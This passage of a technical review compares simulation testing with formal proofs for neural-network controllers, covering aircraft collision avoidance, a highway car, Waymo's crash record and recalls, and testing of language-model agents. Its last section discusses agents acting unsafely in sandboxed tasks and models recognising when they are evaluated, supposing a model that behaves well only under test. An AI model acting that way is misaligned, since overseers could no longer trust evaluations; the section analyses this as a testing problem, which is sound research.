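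The evidence that the network satisfies the contract is the weak point. If 3,000 independent real images produce no violations, the counting rule bounds the violation rate at one in 1,000 images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 1,000 in less than two minutes, so the tests cannot rule out frequent violations, and the proof does not cover what happens after one. Engineers would need far more images, or a proof that the system can tolerate occasional violations. Consecutive images also resemble each other, so a violation caused by glare may last for many images.

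### The size of the problems

The yearly contest for neural-network verifiers has grown. In 2025, eight teams worked on 25 groups of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 30 groups, with 3,618 individual problems. The table shows some of the networks.

| Network in the 2026 contest | Weights and biases | Inputs |
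|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator, based on the work of Katz and colleagues | 203,000 | 4 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A verifier may be able to prove little about a large network in this table. In some of the VGG-16 problems, only a single pixel changes. The vision transformers are much shallower and narrower than usual, to make verification feasible, and classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. Their designers also removed the images that a basic method could already verify and those for which a standard attack had found a counterexample, so the share of problems that a tool solves does not estimate how often a network is safe. The official scores are also relative, with the best tool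 in each group getting 100 points even if it solved only a few of the problems.

By comparison, small networks with few inputs are easy to verify. Kouvaros and colleagues verified another Boeing network, which uses eight inputs to predict collisions during landing and has two layers of 128 nodes. Each query took less than a second.

Closed-loop problems are much smaller than the largest network problems. Sasaki and colleagues applied four tools this year to the same 12 systems as in 2025. The table compares three of these systems with the aircraft studies above.

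| System | State variables | Network | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | three hidden layers | 5 or 20 s |
| Simple model of a car | 4 | one hidden layer of 500 nodes | 10 s |
| Cruise control with a car ahead | 6 | five layers of 20 nodes | 5 s |
| ACAS Xu (Clavière and colleagues) | 5, including two fixed speeds | five networks of 300 hidden nodes | up to 20 s |
| Taxiing aircraft (Katz and colleagues) | 2 | steering network with image generator | unlimited |

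The starting sets can also be narrow. In the simple car model, the initial position varies by only 0.05 units in each direction. None of these closed-loop problems is nearly as complex as a full driving system, which involves cameras, many other road users and a network with millions of weights. Current tools are better suited to small controllers with a few physical inputs, or to simple monitors around larger networks.

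### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain faults. A tool in the contest gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network. A false claim that a property holds may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. This year's second-placed tool is vibecheck, whose developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write its code over two months. Its high score is good evidence that it works on the contest problems, but a developer who cites its proofs in a safety case would need an independent check.

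Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds every result, so an output that the proof places just on the safe side of a limit may end up on the other side in practice. The contest previously allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now check counterexamples against the original property without a tolerance, and treat those that fail only by a tiny margin as a separate category. They acknowledge that results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network. A developer can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter property than the system needs, with a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

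## Systems studied by both simulation and proof

Few researchers have applied simulation and proof to the same system under the same assumptions, as a fair comparison requires. The two most informative studies concern the ACAS Xu networks and a simulated car on a highway. In both, formal analysis found failures that the simulated runs had missed. How much this counts against simulation depends on which runs the researchers chose to simulate.

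### Tracing collisions back to their start

Bak and Tran wanted to prove that the 45 prototype networks never let two aircraft collide, at any speed or direction in the networks' training range. They worked backwards from the collisions, whereas Clavière and colleagues had started from an encounter and computed where it could lead.

Their method depends on rounding. Before a network runs, the software rounds the relative position of the aircraft to a grid of 500 ft squares, their speeds to steps of 100 ft/s, and the ownship's heading to steps of 1.5 degrees. The network can then receive only a finite number of different inputs, and a computer can run it on each of them. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few inputs. The analysis goes as follows:

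1. Divide all collision states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them, covering every combination of position, speeds, heading, last advisory and vertical motion.
2. For each set, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in this earlier set, and keep only the states in which they would have issued that advisory.
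4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, no encounter can end in that collision. If the chain reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, an ordinary encounter can end in the collision. The calculation is exact for the rounded system, so it avoids the surplus states that made many of Clavière and colleagues' results inconclusive.

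A collision in the rounded system might not happen in the original one. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each collision with the unrounded networks, and made the rounding finer if the original system avoided it. They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The table shows four of these counterexamples.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens |
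|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still collide |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is clear of the intruder's path and turns back into it |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship keeps turning right in the last seconds, as the vertical gap closes |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The case in which the ownship turns back is the most worrying. The intruder comes from behind and would have passed about 4,250 ft away if both aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the networks advise a long right turn, and a minute after the start the aircraft are 254 ft apart. The model has perfect sensors and a pilot who obeys instantly, so the advisories must be at fault.

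In the case with the slow intruder, the intruder's direction changes only slightly as it passes directly behind the ownship, but the number that represents it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The advisory switches at that same step, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision.

### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with finer rounding and the ownship's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They checked 3.7 million sets of collision states in about 32 minutes and proved that the rounded system has no collisions in this range. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, where they found the counterexample at 964 ft/s. In it, the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart, just under the 500 ft limit.

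Few unmanned aircraft would benefit from this proof, because the speed it covers, 1,000 ft/s (about 1,100 km/h), is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof could also miss a collision between checks, because the separation is checked only once a second, although this interval cannot create a false counterexample.

The proof also applies only to the rounded system, and the original networks could still fail at these speeds. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to the product by building the rounding into it. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification, though it usually makes performance slightly worse.

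Rounding a network's inputs to a finite grid makes it possible to check every input the network can receive. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran simplified collision-avoidance networks on every entry of the lookup tables they were meant to replicate. They stored the table's advisory wherever a network disagreed with it, and the software checks these corrections before it uses the network. The combination therefore agrees with the table at every grid point. This is a strong result about compression, but it does not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because the combination reproduces any fault in the table. The result also covers states between grid points only if the software rounds them to a grid point first.

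### What 300 million random encounters found

Bak and Tran also tested the original networks by random simulation, using the same ideal sensors and straight-flying intruder as the proof. They drew the directions and speeds uniformly from the full operating range and started each run with the aircraft just out of range of each other. Each batch had 1.5 million runs, the size of an earlier test campaign for these networks. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 in which a vertical gap was closing.

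In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs, so a tester would almost certainly have found that the system was unsafe. With a closing vertical gap, the average was only 0.07 per batch, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, because the aircraft also had to be within 500 ft horizontally at the moment the gap closed.

If collisions occur independently at this rate, the chance that a batch contains none is e^(−0.07), or about 93%. A tester who ran one batch with a closing vertical gap would therefore most likely have seen no collisions. By the counting rule, the tester could then have claimed with 95% confidence that at most one run in 500,000 ends in a collision. This claim would have been true, since the observed rate over all the batches was about one in 21 million. The counterexample at 964 ft/s disproves only the stronger claim that such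 collisions never happen.

Random simulation also gave a misleading picture of when the system fails. In the level-flight collisions, the intruder was fast (998 ft/s on average) and the ownship slow (133 ft/s). One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the reported averages are clear. None of the colliding intruders flew slower than 927 ft/s, so a designer might have concluded that slower intruders were safe. But the backward analysis found a collision with an intruder at 390 ft/s (about 430 km/h) and an ownship at about 120 km/h, the most ordinary speeds of the four counterexamples in the table.

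Such failures are rare among the sampled encounters. The intruder flew slower than 927 ft/s in about 116 million of the level-flight runs, and none of those runs ended in a collision, which puts the rate at no more than roughly one in 39 million. Formal analysis found a failure that random simulation would have needed an enormous number of runs to find, but it could not determine how rare the failure was.

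### Was the aircraft comparison fair?

Uniform sampling is a reasonable match for a proof that covers all speeds equally, but it does not resemble real traffic, so neither 17 collisions per batch nor 0.07 estimates the risk in service. Julian and colleagues had estimated a collision rate of about one in 6,900 encounters, using realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. Bak and Tran object that such a figure does not show whether the noise or the system itself caused the collisions. This is a fair criticism of a single average, but a tester can find out by simulating without noise, as Bak and Tran did.

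The simulations also show how much the networks reduce collisions, which a list of counterexamples cannot. From more than 60,000 ft away, only a narrow range of directions leads within 500 ft of the other aircraft. If neither aircraft turned, about one start in 390 would come that close, or nearly 4,000 per batch. Checking once a second would detect perhaps 3,000 of them. The networks reduced this to 17 in level flight, so in this simplified simulation they prevented more than 99% of collisions, although they also caused some that would not otherwise have happened.

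The study compares a sophisticated proof method with random sampling, the simplest kind of simulation. A guided search, like the ones in the ARCH-COMP contest, might have found the slow-intruder collision much sooner, but Bak and Tran did not test one. Their result is good evidence against relying on random runs to find rare failures, but it provides little evidence about how well the best available search would perform.

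The idealised physics makes the counterexamples more convincing but the proof less so, and more realistic assumptions make proofs harder. An earlier analysis of a simpler system at fixed speeds could allow for sensor error and pilot delay, but it took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute on their large server for the prototype networks at the same speeds, but this did not allow for sensor error or pilot delay.

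### A highway car with a clean test record

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) addresses a shared problem from the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods, in which a neural network drives a car along a highway in the open-source simulator highway-env. The paper covers single-lane driving, where the network receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars, including its own, and chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

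They first proved a rule for any controller, using a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. The car must always be able to stop behind the car ahead, even if that car brakes as hard as possible:

x + v²/(2b) + L < x_lead + v_lead²/(2B)

Here x and v are the car's position and speed, b is the weakest braking it can rely on, B is the strongest braking of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the lead car can brake at 5 m/s², and the car behind can rely on only 4 m/s². The lead car needs 90 m to stop and the car behind needs 112.5 m, so the gap between them has to be at least 22.5 m. If the car behind does not brake immediately, the rule also requires room for the distance it covers before its next decision. A car that starts in a safe position and follows the rule never hits the car ahead in this model, however long the trip.

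The next step was to check whether the network follows the rule. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) had developed a method for this that can handle the squared speeds, described in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. If the network breaks the rule, their tool lists every region of inputs where it does. Because the rule already accounts for the cars' motion, the tool examines only one decision at a time. In one set of their experiments, it took 47 to 300 seconds to complete a proof or list every counterexample, depending partly on the network's size.

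Prebet and colleagues' first network had driven without crashes in the simulator's default traffic, but the tool found 14,917 regions in which the network broke the rule. The researchers then started simulated runs from these regions. With the default traffic, 538 runs ended in a crash, and braking would have prevented every crash.

The default traffic was part of the problem because the other cars, which follow a set of equations designed to study congestion (the Intelligent Driver Model), rarely brake hard. The network therefore had little opportunity to learn how to react to hard braking. When Prebet and colleagues made the lead car perform an emergency stop, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 random runs, although it could have stopped safely from every starting position.

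They repeated the test with a runtime monitor, which brakes when the network's choice breaks the rule, and with a shield, which takes the action the network ranks highest among those the rule allows. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs. The intervention also raised the average driving score, the simulator's own measure of performance, from 5.4 to 16.5.

The 996 crashes are evidence for simulation as much as against it. A tester who had included one hard-braking car would have found the fault in the first few runs, but a simulation includes that case only if someone thinks of it or samples it often enough. The formal model always includes it because it allows the lead car to brake at any moment.

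### Eleven thousand counterexamples after a perfect test

The researchers trained a second network to avoid this fault. During its training, other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision, and most runs began in states from which a crash was avoidable. They also made the network smaller, with two layers of 16 nodes, because verification time grows steeply with size. The second network did not crash in any of 1,000 random runs behind a hard-braking car.

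Verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions in which this network broke the rule. Prebet and colleagues replayed them in the simulator, where 4,852 runs ended in a crash with the default lead car and 8,713 with a lead car that braked hard.

| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, hard-braking lead car | 996 | 0 |
| Number of cars covered by the verification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
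| Regions in which the network breaks the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Replays that crashed, default lead car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Replays that crashed, hard-braking lead car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

A thousand runs without a crash imply a crash probability of at most about 0.3% for starting positions drawn as they were in the test. If each region was replayed once, 79% of the replays behind a hard-braking car crashed. The two figures are compatible because the verifier selects starting positions where the network makes a mistake, and these may be very rare in the random test.

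The number of regions does not measure risk, because a region can be large or tiny and the count does not show how often a car would enter it. The retrained network produced more crashes in the replays than the first one, yet it drove far better in the random runs. The counts also come from different checks, since the second verification allowed more cars and assumed stronger minimum braking.

Here, too, the researchers compared the proof only with random runs. They gave the verifier hours to search for weaknesses, but the thousand test runs involved no search. A fairer test would be to give an optimiser the same computing time and count how many of the failing situations it finds.

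The case is also simple, since the car drives straight, knows the exact positions and speeds of its neighbours, and has only three actions. With more than two cars, the verification assumes that no car further ahead is slower than the one behind it. Neither network passed, even with these simplifications.

### When the specification and the simulator disagree

The written specification for the highway problem defines "brake" as an action that slows the car down. In the networks supplied with the problem, the action instead lowered a target speed by one step. After "brake", a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to its new target of 15 m/s. Even a correct proof based on the specification would therefore not have applied to the simulated car.

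Prebet and colleagues call such a difference a model-to-simulation gap. They avoided this one by training their own networks with a setting that applies the brakes directly, but other differences remained. The specification allows braking power to vary, whereas the default simulator always brakes at full power. A network can therefore learn to rely on stronger brakes than the specification guarantees. The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

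The shield normally intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the formal model predicts. Because of these differences, that rule would have switched the shield off most of the time in highway-env, so the researchers relaxed the condition. The proof covers the formal model and carries over to the simulator only where the two agree, so the absence of crashes with the shield is partly an experimental result.

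In 181 of the retrained network's replays with the default lead car and 40 with the hard-braking one, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which should have been impossible according to the proof. This happened because the simulator advances in short steps and treats the speed as constant within each step, although a braking car slows down continuously.

With steps of h seconds, a simulated car braking from speed v travels about vh/2 too far before it stops. At ten steps a second, the error is 1.5 m for a following car that starts at 30 m/s but only 0.5 m for a lead car that starts at 10 m/s. If both brake, the final gap in the simulation is about a metre too small, so a near miss can appear as a crash. At a hundred steps a second, the error in the gap is about 10 cm.

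Prebet and colleagues confirmed that these crashes disappeared with smaller time steps. In almost all of these cases, however, the crash caused by the network itself remained. Even without the 181 and 40 cases, thousands of crashes are left. Because such artefacts occur, a developer should rerun a suspicious crash with a smaller time step before attributing it to the controller.

Here the proof helped to find an error in the simulator, and simulation revealed where the formal model did not describe the car being tested. Neither method can establish whether the model or the simulator is right, because only measurements of a real car can show how hard it brakes. Prebet and colleagues mostly sided with their formal model because it followed the written specification, but they acknowledge that such a specification may not always exist.

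Other researchers combined the two methods on the same problem. *On the Road Again Safely* (2025) uses statistical model checking, which states a requirement in formal logic and then tests it on random runs. The requirement is precise, but the evidence is still statistical and depends on how the runs are sampled.

### A case in which sampling missed nothing

Formal analysis does not always reveal failures missed in simulation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses a car that has to stop before an obstacle. One network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. For the analysis, a generative model replaces the camera, as in the taxiing study by Katz and colleagues.

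The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into a grid of 10,000 cells. They first simulated many random starting states and image variations in each cell, and found at least one failing run in 3,464 cells. They then proved that all the other 6,536 cells were safe, so the simulations had found a failure in every cell that contained one. Akinwande and colleagues report that plain uniform sampling found most of the failing runs.

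Failures were easier to find by sampling here than with ACAS Xu. The starting state consists of only two numbers, so a dense sample can cover the space well, and failures occurred in more than a third of the cells. But only the proof could show that the search was complete, and the full analysis took 1,043 hours of computing on a powerful graphics processor. The last fifth of the cells took about 880 of those hours.

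This was a large improvement on an earlier verification method, which had left 38% of the cells undecided. For some systems, then, it is sensible to use simulation to identify the unsafe cells and use proofs only on the rest. The procedure marks a whole cell as unsafe after one failing run, so part of that cell may be safe.

Both the proof and the simulated search cover only images that the generative model can produce. These images can vary independently at every step, so some of the failures may depend on changes in lighting that no real camera would record within a twentieth of a second.

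Akinwande and colleagues showed the effect of network size in a colour version of the problem. They compared three networks for estimating distance and gave the verifier about ten hours of computing for each.

| Distance network | Weights and biases | Average error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
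| Full-size attention network | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

The full-size network was more than twice as accurate and by far the hardest to verify. A developer who insists on a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network. Simulation does not require this trade-off, because running a larger network is only slightly slower, while bounding its outputs can be much harder.

In an older study, *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified neural-network controllers for a small autonomous racing car and then tested them on the real car. The verification results correlated strongly with safe driving in surroundings similar to those the team had modelled. The team also recorded patterns of faults in the car's lidar. A proof covers such faults only if the model includes them.

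## What road operation and agent testing have shown

A record of driving on real roads includes whatever a simulator leaves out. One company's driverless cars have now covered enough miles for their record to be compared with an earlier simulation of its software, although the two measure different things.

### Replaying fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes. The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, unmapped roads or speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72.

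An outside engineering firm worked out the vehicles' positions and speeds from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who the client was or what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with the software. It replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move started the crash, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to react, in the other 39.

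A car that keeps to the speed limit would not have been in the same place as a speeding driver, so simply replacing the driver with the software could avoid the crash by luck. The researchers therefore timed the software's start so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted. Each run began before the other vehicle came within sensor range, and the other driver never took evasive action. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

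The software avoided all 52 crashes when it took the initiator's role, and 32 of 39 (82%) when it took the responder's. It made four of the other seven less severe, and in the remaining three another vehicle struck it from behind, as in the original crash. Waymo's summary for the public, *Replaying real life* (2021), states that the software avoided or mitigated 100% of crashes except those in which the car was hit from behind. This is accurate, but the degree of mitigation varied widely. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one case, but only from 48% to 37% in another.

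The perfect score in the initiator role is weaker evidence than it looks. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic. Software that obeys traffic rules avoids such crashes almost by definition, and most human drivers would usually avoid them too. Because the sample included only drivers who had crashed, nearly any replacement would have done better.

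The simulation was also favourable to the software in some respects. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, and most of the surrounding traffic that could have blocked the car's view was missing. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that replaying human crashes cannot reveal every way the software might itself cause a crash.

### The record on the road

Waymo publishes a web page comparing its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers. The page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo's crash data come from reports that every operator must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same cities, adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. The comparison excludes freeways.

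| Outcome, whoever was at fault | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the published differences and percentages. The ranges allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, so they leave out any error in the human rates. One possible source of error is the adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

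These are Waymo's own calculations, but anyone can repeat much of the work because the crash reports are public. Peer-reviewed papers have used the same approach on fewer miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across driverless operators, which requires no mileage figures, and its results are consistent with that finding.

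There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets, but the evidence is much weaker for deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes or deaths over this distance, which is too few for a precise comparison. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

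### Does the record confirm the simulation?

The most useful comparison is by type of crash, although the two sources define the types slightly differently.

| Crash type | Fatal crashes avoided in simulation | Injury crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
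| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The front-to-rear row is a better test of the simulation than the others. In the simulated crashes, the car driven by the software never hit the vehicle ahead, but the software could not prevent other vehicles from hitting the car from behind. A two-car front-to-rear collision has one striking and one struck vehicle, so average drivers are in each role equally often. A car that never struck anyone, but was struck as often as other cars, would therefore have 50% fewer such crashes, which is close to the observed reduction of 48%.

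This agreement supports the broad prediction that the software would rarely start a crash but would still be involved in crashes caused by other people's mistakes. It does not validate the simulator's details, because the simulation tested software from February 2021 on fatal crashes in one city, whereas the record covers later versions and mostly non-fatal crashes in five metropolitan areas. Scanlon and colleagues also did not predict a crash rate, and they describe their results as unsuitable for a comprehensive estimate of safety impact.

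A stricter check would be to fix the software version and publish a predicted rate for each type of crash before the cars drive. Even then, a correct total could hide errors that cancel, for example if the simulator overstated the danger at intersections and understated it near parked cars. Recreating individual crashes and near misses in the simulator would help expose such errors.

Matching crash rates would also say little about dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused an injury. That was the problem with school buses.

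### School buses and a change to the software

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August.

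The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive past the bus. The combination could be dangerous even if neither the feature nor the prediction method was faulty on its own.

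Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles received a corrected version between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to this behaviour.

Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the correction. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Any of those nine that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

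On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

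### What the tests may have missed

These documents show that Waymo released a version with a dangerous behaviour and that further violations followed a correction that had passed the company's validation, but they do not show why. The recall report does not mention simulation or describe the validation, so any claim about what the simulator lacked is an inference.

Waymo may have had no test in which a bus stayed still long enough for the car's software to classify it as blocking the way. Or it may have had such a test, but the simulated bus did not move in a way that triggered the wrong prediction. The test may also have counted a run as safe whenever nobody was hit. Only Waymo's test records could show which of these happened.

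The failure may also have been too rare for a modest number of random tests to reveal. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If there were 2,000 a week during the seven weeks in which the 12 citations occurred, there was about one citation per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, 500 random encounters would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including a failure. The true failure rate was higher, since some violations led to no citation, but the calculation shows how a seemingly thorough test campaign could miss a serious fault.

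Tests of the driving software alone would not reveal the cause of one later incident. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

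In this case, the remote assistant was part of the closed loop. The car would have passed a simulation in which the assistant always answered correctly. To test the whole system, developers would have to include human errors at a realistic rate and check whether the car should accept an answer that contradicts its own camera images. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo claims that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as praising the Austin school district for reducing violations by human drivers, which had exceeded 10,000 a year. Such totals do not prove Waymo's claim, though it may be true, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison needs the number of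 times each group encountered a stopped bus.

### Floods and closed roads

Two recalls in 2026 concerned unusual road conditions. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

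Two months earlier, Waymo had shown a flooded street among the scenes its learned simulator could generate. The recall report does not indicate whether the company had tested its cars in such scenes. In this incident, the car detected the hazard but its software chose the wrong response, so a test limited to perception could have passed it.

The other recall involved software that, according to NHTSA, could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had found the causes, began updating the software on 16 June, and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

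In both cases, Waymo first narrowed the operating conditions. This is a sensible use of an operating record because it reduces the risk before anyone knows whether a new simulation reproduces the fault. However, crash-free miles collected under the restrictions provide no evidence about how the vehicles perform on flooded roads or in construction zones.

### Judging a collision against a simulated human

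On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model.

The company did not name the model in that statement, but it has published one that serves this purpose, called NIEON. It represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. *Collision avoidance effectiveness* describes a test of NIEON on the fatal crashes from the 2021 study, excluding those in which the car was struck from behind. In the cases that required an emergency manoeuvre, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Scanlon and colleagues' figures imply that there were 16 such cases, so the difference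 is two crashes.

NIEON is a much better benchmark than the drivers who actually crashed. But it is given the same behaviour as the automated car, including its speed, until the conflict begins. The comparison therefore measures how well each driver reacts, not whether a careful person would have approached more slowly.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the agency's investigation into that earlier behaviour. The collision happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious in those surroundings.

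A simple calculation shows why the approach speed matters. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. If the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before contact, a car that began braking at the same point and with the same force would have stopped in time from any speed below

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

This is a rough estimate, because a slower car would have arrived later and the child would have moved. Still, driving 2 mph more slowly might have mattered as much as Waymo's faster reaction. If Waymo used NIEON or a similar model, its figure of 14 mph may be a fair estimate of how an attentive driver going 17 mph would have reacted, but it cannot show whether 17 mph was a safe speed.

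The circumstances were also uncertain at first. In its opening document, NHTSA described the child as running from behind a double-parked SUV. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) later reported the safety board's preliminary finding, from video, that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed in front of it. A reconstruction has to get these details right because they determine when a driver could first have seen her and whether a row of cars outside a school should have been a warning.

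### Simulated workplaces for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so testing it properly requires a closed loop. Developers give it a simulated workplace or computer system so that it doesn't delete real files or send real payments during a test.

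An early approach used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presented ToolEmu, in which the second model reads a tool's description and the agent's command, then writes what the tool might return. A third model judges whether the agent did something harmful. Testers can try a new tool without building it, but the second model may invent replies that a real system could not give.

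Ruan and colleagues asked human reviewers to check the failures, and they judged that 68.8% would be valid failures in the real world. This is similar to the share of simulated failures that recurred in Fremont and colleagues' test-track runs, but the evidence here is mostly human judgement rather than repeated tests. Because the figure covers only observed failures, it does not show how many real failures the emulated tools would have hidden.

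*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) replaces the invented replies with real browsers, file systems and messaging programs in an isolated computer environment, where the agents' commands have their actual effects. Across five models, the agents behaved unsafely in 51% to 73% of the tasks that offered an opportunity to do so. Those models are now old, and the tasks were designed to provoke failures, so the percentages are not estimates of how often current agents cause harm at work. Language models still play the agents' colleagues, so part of the simulation gap remains.

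A language-model agent may recognise that it is being tested, a difficulty with no close equivalent in tests of a driving network. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts apart from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The human baseline was 0.92.

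The researchers asked the models to make this judgement, so the result does not show that a model would notice without being asked, or that it would then act differently. If a model did both, running more tests would not solve the problem, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of them. A model that treats a simulated company as harmless fiction might instead take risks there that it would avoid in a real one, so the test would overstate the risk.

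The separation between test and reality can also fail. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations. Developers therefore have to check that a test environment is isolated, just as they have to check that a simulated sensor is accurate. In ToolEmu, an agent cannot affect anyone outside the test because its tools exist only as text. Using working software instead makes the results more realistic, but a mistake in the network settings can then turn a simulated action into a real one.

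## What regulators and standards accept

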